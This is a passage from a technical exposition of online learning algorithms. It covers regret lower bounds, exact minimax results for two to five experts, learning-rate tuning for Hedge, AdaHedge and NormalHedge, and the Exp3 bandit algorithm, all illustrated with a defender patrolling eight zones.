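The square root in the 1997 bound is also necessary, up to a constant factor. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) contains a construction in which exactly one of K actions has a loss of 1 in each round, so the best action's total loss over T rounds is at most T/K. One action, unknown to the learner, takes the loss slightly less often than the others. The difference is so small that on average the learner cannot put more than 2/3 of its probability on that action in any round. Its expected regret is therefore at least a constant times √((T/K) ln K), which has the same form as the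 1997 bound with L̃ = T/K. The constants are far apart, however, and for 8 zones and 10,000 rounds the construction forces a regret of only 2.4, while the 1997 bound allows 74.

### What no learner can beat

The fair-coin losses from the first section give a lower bound on the regret any algorithm can guarantee. On these losses, any learner expects to lose 5,000 in 10,000 rounds. Each zone's total loss is approximately normal, with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50, so the lowest of the eight totals is on average 1.42 standard deviations, or 71, below the mean. Any learner's expected regret, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore 71, so for each learner there is at least one fixed sequence of losses on which its expected regret is 71 or more.

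For large K, the lowest of K normal totals lies about √(2 ln K) standard deviations below the mean. Each standard deviation is √T/2, so the gap is about √(T ln K/2), which is exactly Hedge's upper bound. Seldin calls it "an extremely rare case" for the lower and upper bounds to match even in the constant.

The two bounds match in the limit where T goes to infinity first and K afterwards. Seldin's theorem states the limits in the opposite order. If K grew while T stayed fixed, some action would eventually win every toss. The best action's advantage would then stop at T/2, while √(T ln K/2) kept growing. Even in the right order, the bounds converge slowly. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, the coin tosses force a regret of 162, and Hedge guarantees at most 186.

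This argument requires a separate coin for every action, but if the actions are whole patrol routes, two routes that share a checkpoint also share part of their losses. *Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (2026) studies such overlap in games where a player makes a series of decisions and each complete plan counts as an action. It proves that, despite the overlap, the worst-case regret still grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, and that a version of multiplicative weights achieves this rate.

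### The exact optimum for a few actions

Eight zones are far from the limit of large K, and the gap between 71 and 102 leaves room for a better algorithm. The possible improvement depends on the smallest regret a learner can guarantee against the best possible adversary.

Thomas Cover solved the case of two actions in 1965. Each round, the adversary tosses one coin to decide which action gets a loss. This drives the two total losses apart faster than tossing a separate coin for each action would. For large T, the optimal regret is √(T/2π), or 40 in 10,000 rounds, compared with Hedge's guarantee of 59.

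Fifty years later, Gravin, Peres and Sivan solved the next case, three actions, in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Prediction with Expert Advice* (2017). Their version of the game ends with a small fixed probability after each round. The optimal adversary, which they named COMB, ranks the actions by their results so far and tosses a coin. On heads, the actions in odd positions do well and those in even positions do badly, and on tails the reverse happens. Since each action does well half the time, the learner expects to lose 0.5 per round whatever it does, and the adversary gains only by pushing the best action's total as far from T/2 as it can. The optimal learner against COMB follows each action with the probability that the action will finish best.

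They conjectured that COMB is asymptotically optimal for any number of actions. Erhan Bayraktar, Ibrahim Ekren and Yili Zhang proved this for four actions in 2020, but numerical experiments had already cast doubt on the conjecture for five actions.

The work on five actions relies on a method by Nadejda Drenska and Robert Kohn, who showed that for many rounds the game turns into a differential equation. Let x_i be the learner's regret against action i, rescaled by √T, and let τ be the share of the game that remains. The value U of the game satisfies

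∂U/∂τ = ½ max_v vᵀ(∇²U)v, with U = max_i x_i at the end.

Here v is a list of zeros and ones that describes how the adversary splits the actions into two groups before tossing its coin. The equation resembles the heat equation, except that the adversary chooses the direction in which the heat spreads at every moment. The gradient of U gives the optimal learner's probabilities.

*An explicit solution of the five-expert prediction PDE* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) solves the random-ending version of this equation for five actions. The best split puts ranks 1 and 3 in one group and ranks 2, 4 and 5 in the other, whatever the gaps between the totals. COMB, which moves rank 5 into the group with ranks 1 and 3, is equally good when the top two actions are tied and the third and fourth are tied, and strictly worse otherwise. *Prediction with Five Experts and Geometric Stopping* (Bayraktar, Ekren and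 Nikolaos Kolliopoulos, 2026) independently reaches the same solution with more probabilistic methods. *The finite-horizon five-expert prediction problem* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves that the same split is optimal for a game of known length, which is the defender's situation, and that the optimal regret approaches 45π^(3/2)/(256√2) × √T, or about 0.692√T. Calder and Drenska developed these proofs with help from ChatGPT and Claude and checked most of the argument in the Lean proof assistant.

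With six or more actions, no fixed rule based on rank is optimal throughout the game. *On prediction from expert advice with more than five experts* (Calder and Drenska, 2026) proves this for both ways of ending the game, and also rules out drawing the split at random from a fixed distribution. The adversary's best split must depend on how far apart the totals are, but nobody yet knows how. So COMB is optimal in every position with up to four actions, but not with more. The original conjecture was slightly narrower because it concerned games that start with all actions tied. With five actions, a tie is one of the positions where COMB is still optimal, so refuting the conjecture requires showing that play moves away from such positions. Calder and Drenska announced a proof of this for five or more actions, in a paper that was still in preparation in November 2026.

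The exact values show how much larger Hedge's regret is than the lowest achievable regret. All figures in this table are regrets over 10,000 rounds, calculated from the formulas for large T.

| Actions | Forced by separate fair coins | Exact optimum | Guaranteed by Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 40 | 59 |
| 3 | 42 | 53 | 74 |
| 4 | 51 | 63 | 83 |
| 5 | 58 | 69 | 90 |
| 8 | 71 | unknown, at least 76 | 102 |

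Hedge's worst case is 48% above the optimum for two actions and 30% above it for five. The loop-and-line result shows that tuning η cannot close this gap, and Gravin, Peres and Sivan proved that the wider family of multiplicative-weights rules cannot achieve the exact constant either. The figure of 76 for eight zones comes from an adversary who picks four of the eight at random in every round and gives those four a loss of 1. Calder and Drenska quote the general formula from work by Vladimir Kobzar, Robert Kohn and Zhilei Wang, and prove that the optimum approaches √(T ln K/2) as K grows, so Hedge's percentage gap shrinks toward zero.

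For a defender with eight zones, a perfect algorithm could lower the worst-case guarantee by at most about 26 losses in 10,000 hours. Choosing η poorly or scoring quiet hours badly can easily add more losses than that.

### Low regret with high losses

The bound of 102 applies to expected regret. In a single run, the actual total loss exceeds the expected total by more than 122 with probability at most 5%, by a standard inequality for sums of bounded random terms. The regret is therefore at most 224 with probability at least 95%, even against an adversary that reacts to past patrols.

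The guarantee is weak early on. With η = 0.041, the regret bound after t rounds is 51 + 0.0051t. After 100 rounds the bound is about 51.5, or half a loss per round, which guarantees very little. After 1,000 rounds it is about 56, or 0.056 per round, which is small enough to be useful.

The bound limits the gap between Hedge's loss and that of the best fixed action, not the loss itself. Suppose an intruder comes every hour and picks one of the eight zones at random. A patrol that stays in one zone misses about seven intruders in eight, and so does Hedge. Hedge's expected loss is 8,750, while the luckiest zone's is about 8,700. The regret of 50 is well within the guarantee, but most of the intruders still get through. To stop more of them, the defender needs a second patrol or better locks, since no way of choosing among these eight actions would help.

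In other cases a better schedule exists but is not on the list. If the intruder comes through zone 2 in odd hours and zone 6 in even hours, the best fixed zone loses 5,000, while a guard who noticed the pattern would lose nothing. Hedge keeps only running totals, which barely reflect the pattern, and its guarantee allows an expected loss of up to 5,102.

The bound grows slowly as actions are added because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With full information the defender can work out what any schedule would have lost, so "alternate between zones 2 and 6" can be a ninth action, which raises the bound only from 102 to 105. Adding 1,000 schedules raises it to 186. If one of them fits the intruder's habits, Hedge's expected loss will be at most 186 above that schedule's loss, instead of about 5,000. Under bandit feedback, long lists of separate actions increase regret much more,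 because the unavoidable regret grows with √K.

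## Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate that minimises Hedge's regret bound is η = √(8 ln K/T), or 0.041 for K = 8 zones and T = 10,000 rounds. A defender often can't use this formula because the number of rounds isn't known in advance. The formula is also designed for the worst possible losses, and on easier ones Hedge would learn much faster with a higher rate. Most of the other rules for setting η address one or both of these problems.

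### What a wrong rate costs

The two terms of the bound, ln K/η and ηT/8, are equal at the best rate. Multiplying this rate by c multiplies the second term by c and divides the first by c, so the bound grows by a factor of (c + 1/c)/2. The bound is therefore the same whether the rate is too high or too low by a given factor.

| η is wrong by a factor of | Bound grows by a factor of | Bound for the defender |
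|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 102 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 127 |
| 4 | 2.125 | 217 |
| 10 | 5.05 | 515 |

Small errors in the learning rate therefore do little harm. The rate depends on the square root of T, so a defender who plans for 10,000 rounds but plays 40,000 uses only twice the best rate, and the bound is 25% above the best one for 40,000 rounds. Hartline points out that more rounds call for a slower rate and more actions for a faster one. The number of actions matters little, though, since going from 8 zones to 8,000 addresses only doubles η. A fixed rate eventually fails if the game never ends. At 0.041, the bound rises by 0.005 every round, so the learner is not no-regret.

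Hedge can have very high regret if the learning rate is so low that it stays close to uniform, or so high that it behaves like follow the leader. Suppose zone 5 has a loss of 0 in every round and the other seven zones have a loss of 1. At η = 0.0001, Hedge's regret after 10,000 rounds is about 8,050, not much better than the 8,750 of a patrol that picks zones uniformly. On the alternating two-zone sequence where follow the leader did badly, the better zone loses an average of 0.5 per round. Hedge loses 0.993 per round with η = 10 and 0.505 with η = 0.041.

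### When the horizon is unknown

The oldest remedy for an unknown horizon is the doubling trick. The defender runs Hedge for 1 round, then restarts it for 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time using the best rate for that block's length. Each block's regret bound is √2 times the previous one, so their sum stays within a constant factor of the last. For 10,000 rounds the total bound is 277, compared with 102 for a defender who knew the horizon. Each restart also discards everything learned so far.

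A decreasing rate needs no restarts. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2019), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, use

η_t = 2√(ln K/t)

in round t and apply it to the total losses since the beginning. For any rate that never increases, the regret is at most ln K/η_T plus one eighth of the sum of all the rates used. With this schedule each part is at most √(T ln K)/2, which gives a bound of √(T ln K) at every T simultaneously. For the defender that is 144. The rate starts at 2.9, passes 0.041 at round 5,000 and ends at 0.029.

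The decreasing rate has a slightly worse worst-case guarantee than a rate tuned to a known T, but the two compare very differently on the sequence in which zone 5 is always best.

| Version of Hedge | Guarantee for any losses | Regret when zone 5 always has loss 0 and the rest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, T known | 102 | 51 |
| Doubling trick | 277 | 162 |
| Decreasing rate | 144 | 1.7 |

A constant rate suited to 10,000 rounds is so low that Hedge needs a few dozen rounds to move its patrols to zone 5, although the first round's losses already show that zone 5 is best. With the doubling trick, Hedge has to make this move again after every restart. The decreasing rate is high at the start, when a high rate helps most. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that on these losses the regret of the constant and doubling versions keeps growing like √T.

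They also prove that the decreasing rate adapts to random losses. Suppose the losses in different rounds are independent draws from one distribution, and the best zone's mean loss is at least Δ lower than every other zone's. With three or more zones, the expected regret against that best zone is then at most (4 ln K + 25)/Δ, however long the game lasts.

The proof splits the game into two phases. In roughly the first (ln K)/Δ² rounds, another zone can look best by chance, and the worst-case bound limits the regret there to about (ln K)/Δ. After that, the best zone's lead is very likely to be at least Δt/2. The rate falls only like 1/√t while the lead grows like t, so their product, which determines the other zones' probabilities, grows like √t. Those probabilities shrink like exp(−constant × √t), and their sum over all later rounds is finite. With a rate at least this high, Hedge therefore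 starts to avoid the bad zones at about the time the evidence against them becomes reliable, whatever the gap is.

For 8 zones the bound is 33/Δ. With a gap of 0.5 that is 67, well below the worst-case bound of 144 at 10,000 rounds. With a gap of 0.1 it is 333, so the worst-case bound is better. The simulations are more encouraging. With ten actions and a gap of 0.1, the decreasing rate's regret stayed small and stopped growing, and was close to that of follow the leader, while the constant and doubling versions did clearly worse. Mourtada and Gaïffas conclude that the decreasing rate is preferable even when T is known. A defender who expects a capable adversary throughout may still prefer the constant rate, because its worst-case bound is 102 rather than 144.

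A bound similar to theirs holds even if an adversary picks the losses, provided one zone's lead over all the others eventually grows at a steady rate. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li (2025), in *From Many Models, One*, extend the constant-regret result to random losses that depend on earlier ones, as long as the dependence fades quickly enough. For example, a busy night might make the next night more likely to be busy.

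The decreasing rate depends only on the round number, though. Suppose zone 5's loss is exactly 0.02 below every other zone's in every round. One round is enough to identify the best zone, but a rate designed for differences of up to 1 shifts probability toward it slowly when its lead grows by only 0.02 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, the decreasing rate has a regret of about 39, compared with 0.02 for follow the leader.

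### Tuning from the losses themselves

AdaHedge sets its rate from what has happened so far. It relies on the mix loss, which expresses as a loss how much the sum of Hedge's weights shrinks in a round:

m_t = −(1/η) ln Σ_a p_t(a) exp(−η ℓ_t(a)).

Let h_t be Hedge's expected loss in round t. The difference δ_t = h_t − m_t is the mixability gap. It is never negative, and by Hoeffding's lemma it is at most η/8. In the three-zone example with η = 0.5, the first round has h = 0.5 and m = 0.459, so the gap is 0.041, below the bound of 0.0625.

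With a constant η, the regret is at most ln K/η plus the sum of the gaps. The usual analysis replaces that sum with its upper bound, ηT/8, so choosing η this way requires knowing T in advance. In *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013) use the observed sum instead.

1. Start with an infinite η, which in the first round means equal probabilities.
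2. Compute the probabilities from the total losses and the current η.
3. After seeing the losses, compute h_t and m_t and add their difference to a running total, Δ_t. (While η is infinite, m_t is the increase in the leader's total loss.)
4. Set the next rate to ln K/Δ_t.

The rate never rises, and it falls only as the gaps add up. A gap is small if all zones have nearly the same loss, or if nearly all the probability is on one zone. When zone 5 always has a loss of 0 and the others always have a loss of 1, the rate drops to 2.4 after the first round and settles near 1.8, and the regret is 1.4. If instead half the probability is on losing zones in every round, the gaps stay near η/8 and the rate falls to about 0.029 by round 10,000, the same value as under the decreasing schedule.

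The regret is at most 2Δ_T. De Rooij and colleagues turn this into a bound in terms of L*, the best action's total loss:

2√((L*(T − L*)/T) ln K) + (16/3) ln K + 2.

For the defender, this bound is at most 157, reached when the best zone loses half the time. Adding the same amount to every zone's loss in a round, or multiplying all the losses by a constant, does not change AdaHedge's probabilities. The defender can therefore enter losses in pounds without knowing their range, and it does not matter how quiet hours are scored. In the earlier example, where intruders came in 1,000 hours and a patrol in zone 5 would have stopped them in 800, the bound is 53 whether a quiet hour counts as 0 or 1. In the example where zone 5 is better by only 0.02, AdaHedge's regret is 0.03.

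*Adaptive Hedge* (van Erven, Koolen and colleagues, 2011) introduced an earlier version, which set a limit on the total gap for each learning rate and restarted Hedge with a lower rate when the gap reached that limit. The later version does not restart, so it never has to relearn the weights.

### Where AdaHedge is too cautious

To see how the rate affects performance, de Rooij and colleagues built four sequences of 1,000 rounds with two actions. After a hand-picked first round, each round gives a loss of 1 to exactly one action, chosen to keep the second action's lead close to a target. They compared seven algorithms: follow the leader, Hedge with η = 1, Hedge with the worst-case rate of 0.0745, AdaHedge, FlipFlop, NormalHedge and a 2008 algorithm by Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale. Hazan and Kale's algorithm had the lowest regret on the first sequence but did badly on the second and third.

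| Second action's lead | Low regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| Around 0, changing hands every round | Worst-case rate, AdaHedge | Follow the leader (about 500), η = 1 |
| Always 1 or 2 after the first round | Follow the leader (0.5), FlipFlop, NormalHedge | η = 1, worst-case rate, AdaHedge |
| Grows like t^0.4, to 16 | Follow the leader, η = 1, FlipFlop, NormalHedge | Worst-case rate, AdaHedge |
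| Grows like t^0.6, to 64 | Follow the leader, η = 1, FlipFlop, NormalHedge, AdaHedge | Worst-case rate |

The second sequence alternates like the first, but it opens with two losses in a row for the first action, so the second action never loses its lead. A learner that always followed the leader would be right throughout. A few early rounds with large gaps cause AdaHedge to lower its learning rate. This evens out its probabilities, which makes the next gaps larger than they would otherwise be, so it lowers the rate again. Its regret ends up close to the worst-case bound on data that follow-the-leader handles almost perfectly. An attacker could deliberately set off this loop with a short spell of erratic behaviour, although AdaHedge's guarantee would still hold.

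An intermediate rate does not solve the problem. On the second sequence, the regret of a constant rate is greatest when η is about 1, which is high enough for the latest loss to shift the weights but too low for them to concentrate on the leader.

FlipFlop alternates between follow the leader and AdaHedge. It keeps a separate total of the gaps for each, and switches when the total for the one in use becomes too large relative to the other. Its regret is at most 5.64 times that of follow the leader, plus 4.64. Follow the leader's regret is at most the number of times the lead changes, so FlipFlop's regret is low when the lead rarely changes. Its guarantee on hard data is weaker, about 500 for the defender instead of 157. The patrol's destination is also fully predictable while FlipFlop follows the leader, unless there is a tie.

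Higher rates tend to do better in practice. De Rooij and colleagues cite work on forecasting electricity consumption in which rates above the theoretical ones did better. When Ballarin and colleagues combined forecasts of US economic growth, follow the leader and AdaHedge did especially well, with much smaller errors than single models or conventional averages. But electricity consumption and economic growth don't adapt to defeat the forecaster's method, as an intruder might, so these results are weak evidence that follow the leader would work against an intruder. They support AdaHedge more strongly, because it also has a theoretical guarantee that holds against an adversary.

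### NormalHedge, which has no rate

*A Parameter-free Hedging Algorithm* (Chaudhuri, Freund and Hsu, 2009) presents NormalHedge, which has no learning rate. R(a) is the learner's total expected loss so far minus action a's total loss, or 0 if that difference is negative. The algorithm finds the number c at which the average of exp(R(a)²/(2c)) over all K actions equals e (about 2.718). It then gives each action a probability proportional to R(a) exp(R(a)²/(2c)), so an action that has done worse than the learner gets a probability of 0.

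In the three-zone example, the first round's losses are 1, 0 and 0.5 and the learner's is 0.5, so R is −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Only zone 2 has a lower loss than the learner, so NormalHedge gives it all the probability in round 2, whereas Hedge with η = 0.5 gave it 42%. Zone 2 then has a loss of 1, all three values of R become 0.5, and the probabilities are equal again. NormalHedge thus changes its probabilities much more abruptly than Hedge in the early rounds. In later rounds, too, it may leave several zones without patrols, which is awkward if the attacker can see the schedule.

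NormalHedge's main advantage is on long lists of actions with many near-copies, such as 1,000 patrol schedules that differ by a few minutes. The usual formulas set η from the total number of schedules, although only a few dozen may be distinct. Chaudhuri and colleagues tested this by copying each of 126 distinct actions many times. The copies had no effect on NormalHedge. A version of Hedge with a rate based on the full count did worse as the number of copies grew, except when only one of the distinct actions was good.

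NormalHedge also bounds regret against the worst action in the best fraction f of actions. As t grows, this bound approaches √(3t(1 + ln(1/f))) for every f at once. For the best tenth of the schedules, ln(1/f) is ln 10 whether there are 100 schedules or a million. Hedge can give a similar guarantee for one chosen f, but only if η is set for that f.

A defender with eight zones has better-supported choices than NormalHedge, whose proven guarantee is poor for short games. For 8 zones the formula gives 304 after 10,000 rounds, but the full bound, with the terms that fade as t grows, is still over 1,100. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analyses a modified version whose bound depends on how much the actions' losses differ from the learner's, as AdaHedge's does. That bound also includes a starting allowance, which keeps it above 320 for 8 zones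 even if the losses never differ. NormalHedge did well in three of the four constructed sequences, but de Rooij and colleagues could not explain its relatively high regret in the other.

### Losses that arrive in batches

Many defenders can't update every hour. If an analyst reviews the footage once a day, Hedge must use the same probabilities for 24 rounds, and one bad choice costs up to 24 times as much. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, let an adversary decide when the learner may update. If the batches have lengths b_1, b_2 and so on, then T in the regret bound becomes the sum of their squares, S:

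ln K/η + ηS/8, with the best rate η = √(8 ln K/S).

With a batch of 1 in every round, S equals T, so the best rate and the bound stay the same. With daily batches over 10,000 hours, S is about 240,000, the best rate is 0.0083 and the bound is about 500. A defender who kept the rate for hourly feedback, 0.041, would have a bound of about 1,270. Long batches add disproportionately to S because their sizes are squared. If the cameras fail for 1,000 hours, that one batch adds 1,000,000 to S, about four times as much as all the daily batches together. Qiao and Wu prove that regret proportional to √S is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors, as long as no single batch is too large a part of the whole.

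When the batch lengths are not known in advance, the ordinary doubling trick can fail. The learner guesses S and doubles the guess when the batches exceed it, but a single batch may exceed it a thousandfold before its length is known. In one family of examples, this gives regret proportional to T, while a learner who knew the lengths would have had at most about T^(3/4). The repaired version sets the next guess to twice the sum of squares since the last restart. AdaHedge is another option because it doesn't need to know the range of the losses. The defender enters each batch's total losses as one round, and by AdaHedge's variance bound, the main term of its regret is then at most √2 times that of the best fixed rate.

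### Losses with no upper limit

Every rule so far assumes a largest possible loss, though AdaHedge doesn't need it as an input. Suppose most intrusions cost £800 but one in many thousands costs £2 million. If the defender rescales by the largest loss, an ordinary intrusion becomes 0.0004 and Hedge barely changes its weights in response. If the defender rescales by the ordinary loss, a single £2 million intrusion determines where patrols go for years.

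Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, assume only that disasters are rare enough for the mean of |loss|^s to be at most some number θ, where s is more than 1 and at most 2. They prove that the smallest achievable regret grows like

(θT)^(1/s) (ln K)^(1−1/s).

For s = 2 this is the familiar √(θT ln K). For s = 1.5, regret grows like T^(2/3), because the learner takes longer to identify the dangerous zones when large losses are rare. If one zone never has a loss and each of the others very occasionally has an enormous one, an hour without losses gives the learner almost no information about which zone is safe, so it has to wait for the enormous losses.

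If the defender knows s and θ, a small change to Hedge achieves the best growth rate. In round t, it uses the cutoff C_t = (θt/(1 + ln K))^(1/s) and a learning rate of 1/C_t. It updates each zone using the zone's loss minus Hedge's expected loss for the round, but replaces this difference with 0 if its absolute value exceeds C_t. With θ = 1, the learning rate at round 10,000 is 0.018 for s = 2 and 0.0046 for s = 1.5. Losses ignored by the update still count towards the regret, but the assumption about the mean limits how much they can add.

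Shibukawa and Ito also give an algorithm that needs neither s nor θ and has the same growth rate. It keeps a separate scale for each action and increases it cautiously after a very large loss. Earlier methods square such losses when they update the scale, so a single one can make them adapt too slowly for a long time.

### Matching the rule to the situation

| What the defender knows | Rule |
|---|---|
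| The horizon T, with a capable adversary likely throughout | η = √(8 ln K/T) |
| A limit L̃ on the best zone's total loss, well below T/4 | η = ln(1 + √(2 ln K/L̃)), the same as Freund and Schapire's β |
| Only that losses lie between 0 and 1 | η_t = 2√(ln K/t), applied to total losses |
| Neither the horizon nor the range of losses, or many rounds are quiet | AdaHedge, η_t = ln K/Δ_{t−1} |
| The list of actions is long and full of near-copies | NormalHedge |
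| Updates are possible only after batches of known lengths | η = √(8 ln K/S), where S is the sum of squared lengths |
| Rare losses may be enormous | Hedge with a cutoff, or the version that needs neither s nor θ |

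## How Exp3 learns from the chosen action alone

Hedge's update needs the result of every zone, but under bandit feedback the patrol doesn't learn the results of the seven zones it did not visit. Exp3 estimates the missing results and runs Hedge on the estimates. The name stands for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Exploration means visiting a zone to learn about it, and exploitation means visiting the zone that looks best.

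### One round of Exp3

Auer and colleagues built the 1995 version around Hedge as a separate subroutine and used rewards, r_t(a) = 1 − ℓ_t(a), instead of losses. Each round has five steps.

1. Take Hedge's current distribution over the zones, q_t(a).
2. Mix in some uniform choice: p_t(a) = (1 − γ) q_t(a) + γ/K.
3. Draw a zone A_t with the probabilities p_t, send the patrol there and observe its reward.
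4. Fill in a complete list of estimated rewards. The visited zone gets r̂_t(A_t) = r_t(A_t)/p_t(A_t), and the other seven get 0.
5. Multiply the list by γ/K, which brings every entry between 0 and 1, and give it to Hedge as if it were the real rewards.

The journal version, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, merges the two programs. It starts every weight at 1, uses each weight's share of the total as q_t(a), and replaces step 5 with

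w_{t+1}(a) = w_t(a) · exp(γ r̂_t(a)/K).

This is Hedge with a learning rate of γ/K, so the defender only has to choose γ. Only the visited zone's weight changes, and only if the reward was above 0.

Updating only the visited zone was a mistake in plain Hedge, but step 4 corrects for how often each zone is visited. A zone that gets half of the patrols produces four times as many results as one that gets an eighth, but each of its results counts a quarter as much.

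### Why the estimate is right on average

Suppose the past rounds have fixed p_t, and the adversary has set the rewards without seeing the draw. The patrol visits zone a with probability p_t(a), so the mean of its estimate is

p_t(a) · r_t(a)/p_t(a) + (1 − p_t(a)) · 0 = r_t(a).

The estimate is therefore unbiased for every zone in every round, including zones the patrol did not visit. If zone 3 has a reward of 0.6 and a probability of 0.2, its estimate is 0.6/0.2 = 3 when the patrol visits it and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6. The divisor must be p_t, the probability used to draw the zone. Dividing by Hedge's own q_t instead would overrate zones to which Hedge gives very little probability.

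An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one round. The mean of its square is p_t(a) · (r_t(a)/p_t(a))² = r_t(a)²/p_t(a), which is large when the probability is small. If a zone has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 1, its estimate is 100 in about one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest.

### Two updates by hand

With K = 8 zones and γ = 0.031, roughly the value the 2002 formula gives for 10,000 rounds, every zone has a probability of 1/8 in the first round. If the patrol stops an intruder in zone 5, for a reward of 1, the estimated reward is 1/(1/8) = 8 and the zone's weight grows by a factor of exp(0.031 × 8/8) = 1.03. Zone 5's probability rises from 0.125 to 0.128, and each other zone's falls to 0.1245.

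Suppose that much later zone 2 has lost almost all its share of the weight. Uniform choice still gives it the minimum probability, γ/K = 0.0039, so the patrol goes there about once in 258 rounds. If the patrol stops an intruder on one of those visits, the estimate is 258 and the exponent is 0.031 × 258/8 = 1, so the zone's weight grows by a factor of e, or about 2.72.

| Probability of the visited zone | Estimate for a reward of 1 | Exponent | Weight grows by a factor of |
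|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| 0.125 | 8 | 0.031 | 1.03 |
| 0.0039 (the minimum) | 258 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 0.0001 (impossible with mixing) | 10,000 | 39 | about 7 × 10¹⁶ |

The exponent never exceeds 1, because every probability is at least γ/K and so every estimate is at most K/γ. Without the mixing in step 2, one lucky visit to a neglected zone could outweigh everything learned before, as the last row shows. With mixing, such a visit to a zone with 0.01% of the weight raises its share to only about 0.027%, and its probability from 0.0040 to 0.0041.

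How quiet hours are scored matters more for Exp3 than for Hedge. If a quiet hour counts as a reward of 0 in every zone, the weights don't change. If it counts as a reward of 1 in every zone, the visited zone gains weight merely because the patrol was there. These gains are equal across zones only on average, so they add noise to the choice of zone.

### The regret proof

Like the proof for Hedge, the 2002 proof tracks the total weight, but it differs in steps 2, 3 and 5. Let G be Exp3's total reward, G* the total reward of the best zone, and W_t the total weight after t rounds.

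1. The total weight changes by the average factor: W_t/W_{t−1} = Σ_a q_t(a) exp(γ r̂_t(a)/K).
2. Hoeffding's lemma with its constant of 1/8 needs values between 0 and 1, and the estimates can reach K/γ. The proof instead uses e^z ≤ 1 + z + (e − 2)z², which holds for z ≤ 1. Mixing keeps every exponent in that range. The ratio is therefore at most 1 + (γ/K) Σ_a q_t(a) r̂_t(a) + (e − 2)(γ/K)² Σ_a q_t(a) r̂_t(a)².
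3. The patrol's zone comes from p_t, not q_t. Since q_t(a) ≤ p_t(a)/(1 − γ), the proof can replace one with the other at the cost of that factor. Only one estimate is above 0, so the sums become simple: Σ_a p_t(a) r̂_t(a) is the reward received, and Σ_a p_t(a) r̂_t(a)² is at most Σ_a r̂_t(a).
4. Taking logarithms, adding up the rounds and comparing the total with the final weight of any one zone j gives
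 G ≥ (1 − γ) Σ_t r̂_t(j) − K ln K/γ − (e − 2)(γ/K) Σ_t Σ_a r̂_t(a).
5. Averaging over the learner's draws turns each estimate into the true reward, because the estimates are unbiased. The double sum becomes the total reward of all K zones, which is at most K·G*. Choosing the best zone as j gives
 G* − E[G] ≤ (e − 1)γG* + K ln K/γ.

Bandit feedback increases the regret bound through its squared terms. With full information, the sum Σ_a p_t(a) r_t(a)² is at most 1. With estimates, the mean square for each action is r_t(a)²/p_t(a), so the p_t(a) cancels and the sum is on average Σ_a r_t(a)², which can be as large as K. The term that grows with the learning rate is then up to K times larger, while the other term, ln K divided by the learning rate, stays the same. Choosing the learning rate to balance the two multiplies the bound by √K. *Hedge and Exp3 for sequential decision-making* (Cesari and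 Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) relates this factor to the amount of data, since the learner sees only one of the K losses each round.

A zone's total reward is at most T, and choosing the best γ for that limit gives a bound of 2.63√(TK ln K). For the defender, the bound is 1,070, or 0.107 per round, compared with 102 for Hedge with cameras. The factor √K = √8 ≈ 2.8 accounts for only part of the difference. Most of the rest comes from the mixing and from looser inequalities.

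### From T^(2/3) to √T

The 1995 bound grew like T^(2/3). Auer and colleagues took Hedge's guarantee for rewards between 0 and 1 as given and applied it to the scaled estimates. Their Hedge multiplied a weight by 1 + α for a scaled reward of 1, and the result was

G* − E[G] ≤ (γ + α/2)G* + K ln K/(αγ).

Both parameters must be small to keep the first term small, but the second term has their product in the denominator, so it grows as they shrink. The best compromise gives (3/∛2) · T^(2/3) (K ln K)^(1/3).

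| | 1995 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of uniform choices, 10,000 rounds | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Largest factor in one update | 1.19 | 2.72 |
| Regret bound, 10,000 rounds | 2,820 | 1,070 |
| Regret bound, 1,000,000 rounds | 60,800 | 10,700 |

The 2002 algorithm is the 1995 one with α = e − 1, or about 1.72. The older bound is useless at that value because its α/2 term alone is 0.86. The 2002 paper improved the bound by reworking Hedge's proof instead of applying Hedge's general guarantee. That guarantee has to allow for rewards near the top of the range in every round, and here the top of the range is an estimate of K/γ. But an estimate that large is possible only for a zone the patrol visits with probability γ/K. The 2002 proof uses the average of the squared estimates, in which the size of an estimate and its rarity cancel, and this reduces the corresponding term by a factor of about 1/γ.

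### Running on losses, without uniform choice

Cesari and Cesa-Bianchi present a version that uses losses and has no γ. It chooses zone a with probability proportional to exp(−η × its total estimated loss), where the estimate is the observed loss divided by the zone's probability. Mixing was necessary because a huge estimated reward could make a weight explode. A huge estimated loss can only shrink a weight towards 0, and the inequality e^(−z) ≤ 1 − z + z²/2 holds for every z ≥ 0, however large. The rest of the proof goes through as before and gives an expected regret of at most

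ln K/η + ηKT/2.

The learning rate η = √(2 ln K/(KT)) minimises the regret bound, giving √(2TK ln K), or 577 for the defender. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) also analyses a decreasing rate, √(ln K/(Kt)), for an unknown horizon, with a bound of 2√(TK ln K), or 816.

This version still explores without being forced to. *Lecture 23* (Kandasamy, Yang and Chen, 2023) explains that only the visited zone can lose weight, so the others become more likely whenever a visit goes badly. With rewards, a successful visit makes the same zone more likely next time, and without mixing the learner might never discover that another zone had become better.

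### Large errors in a single run

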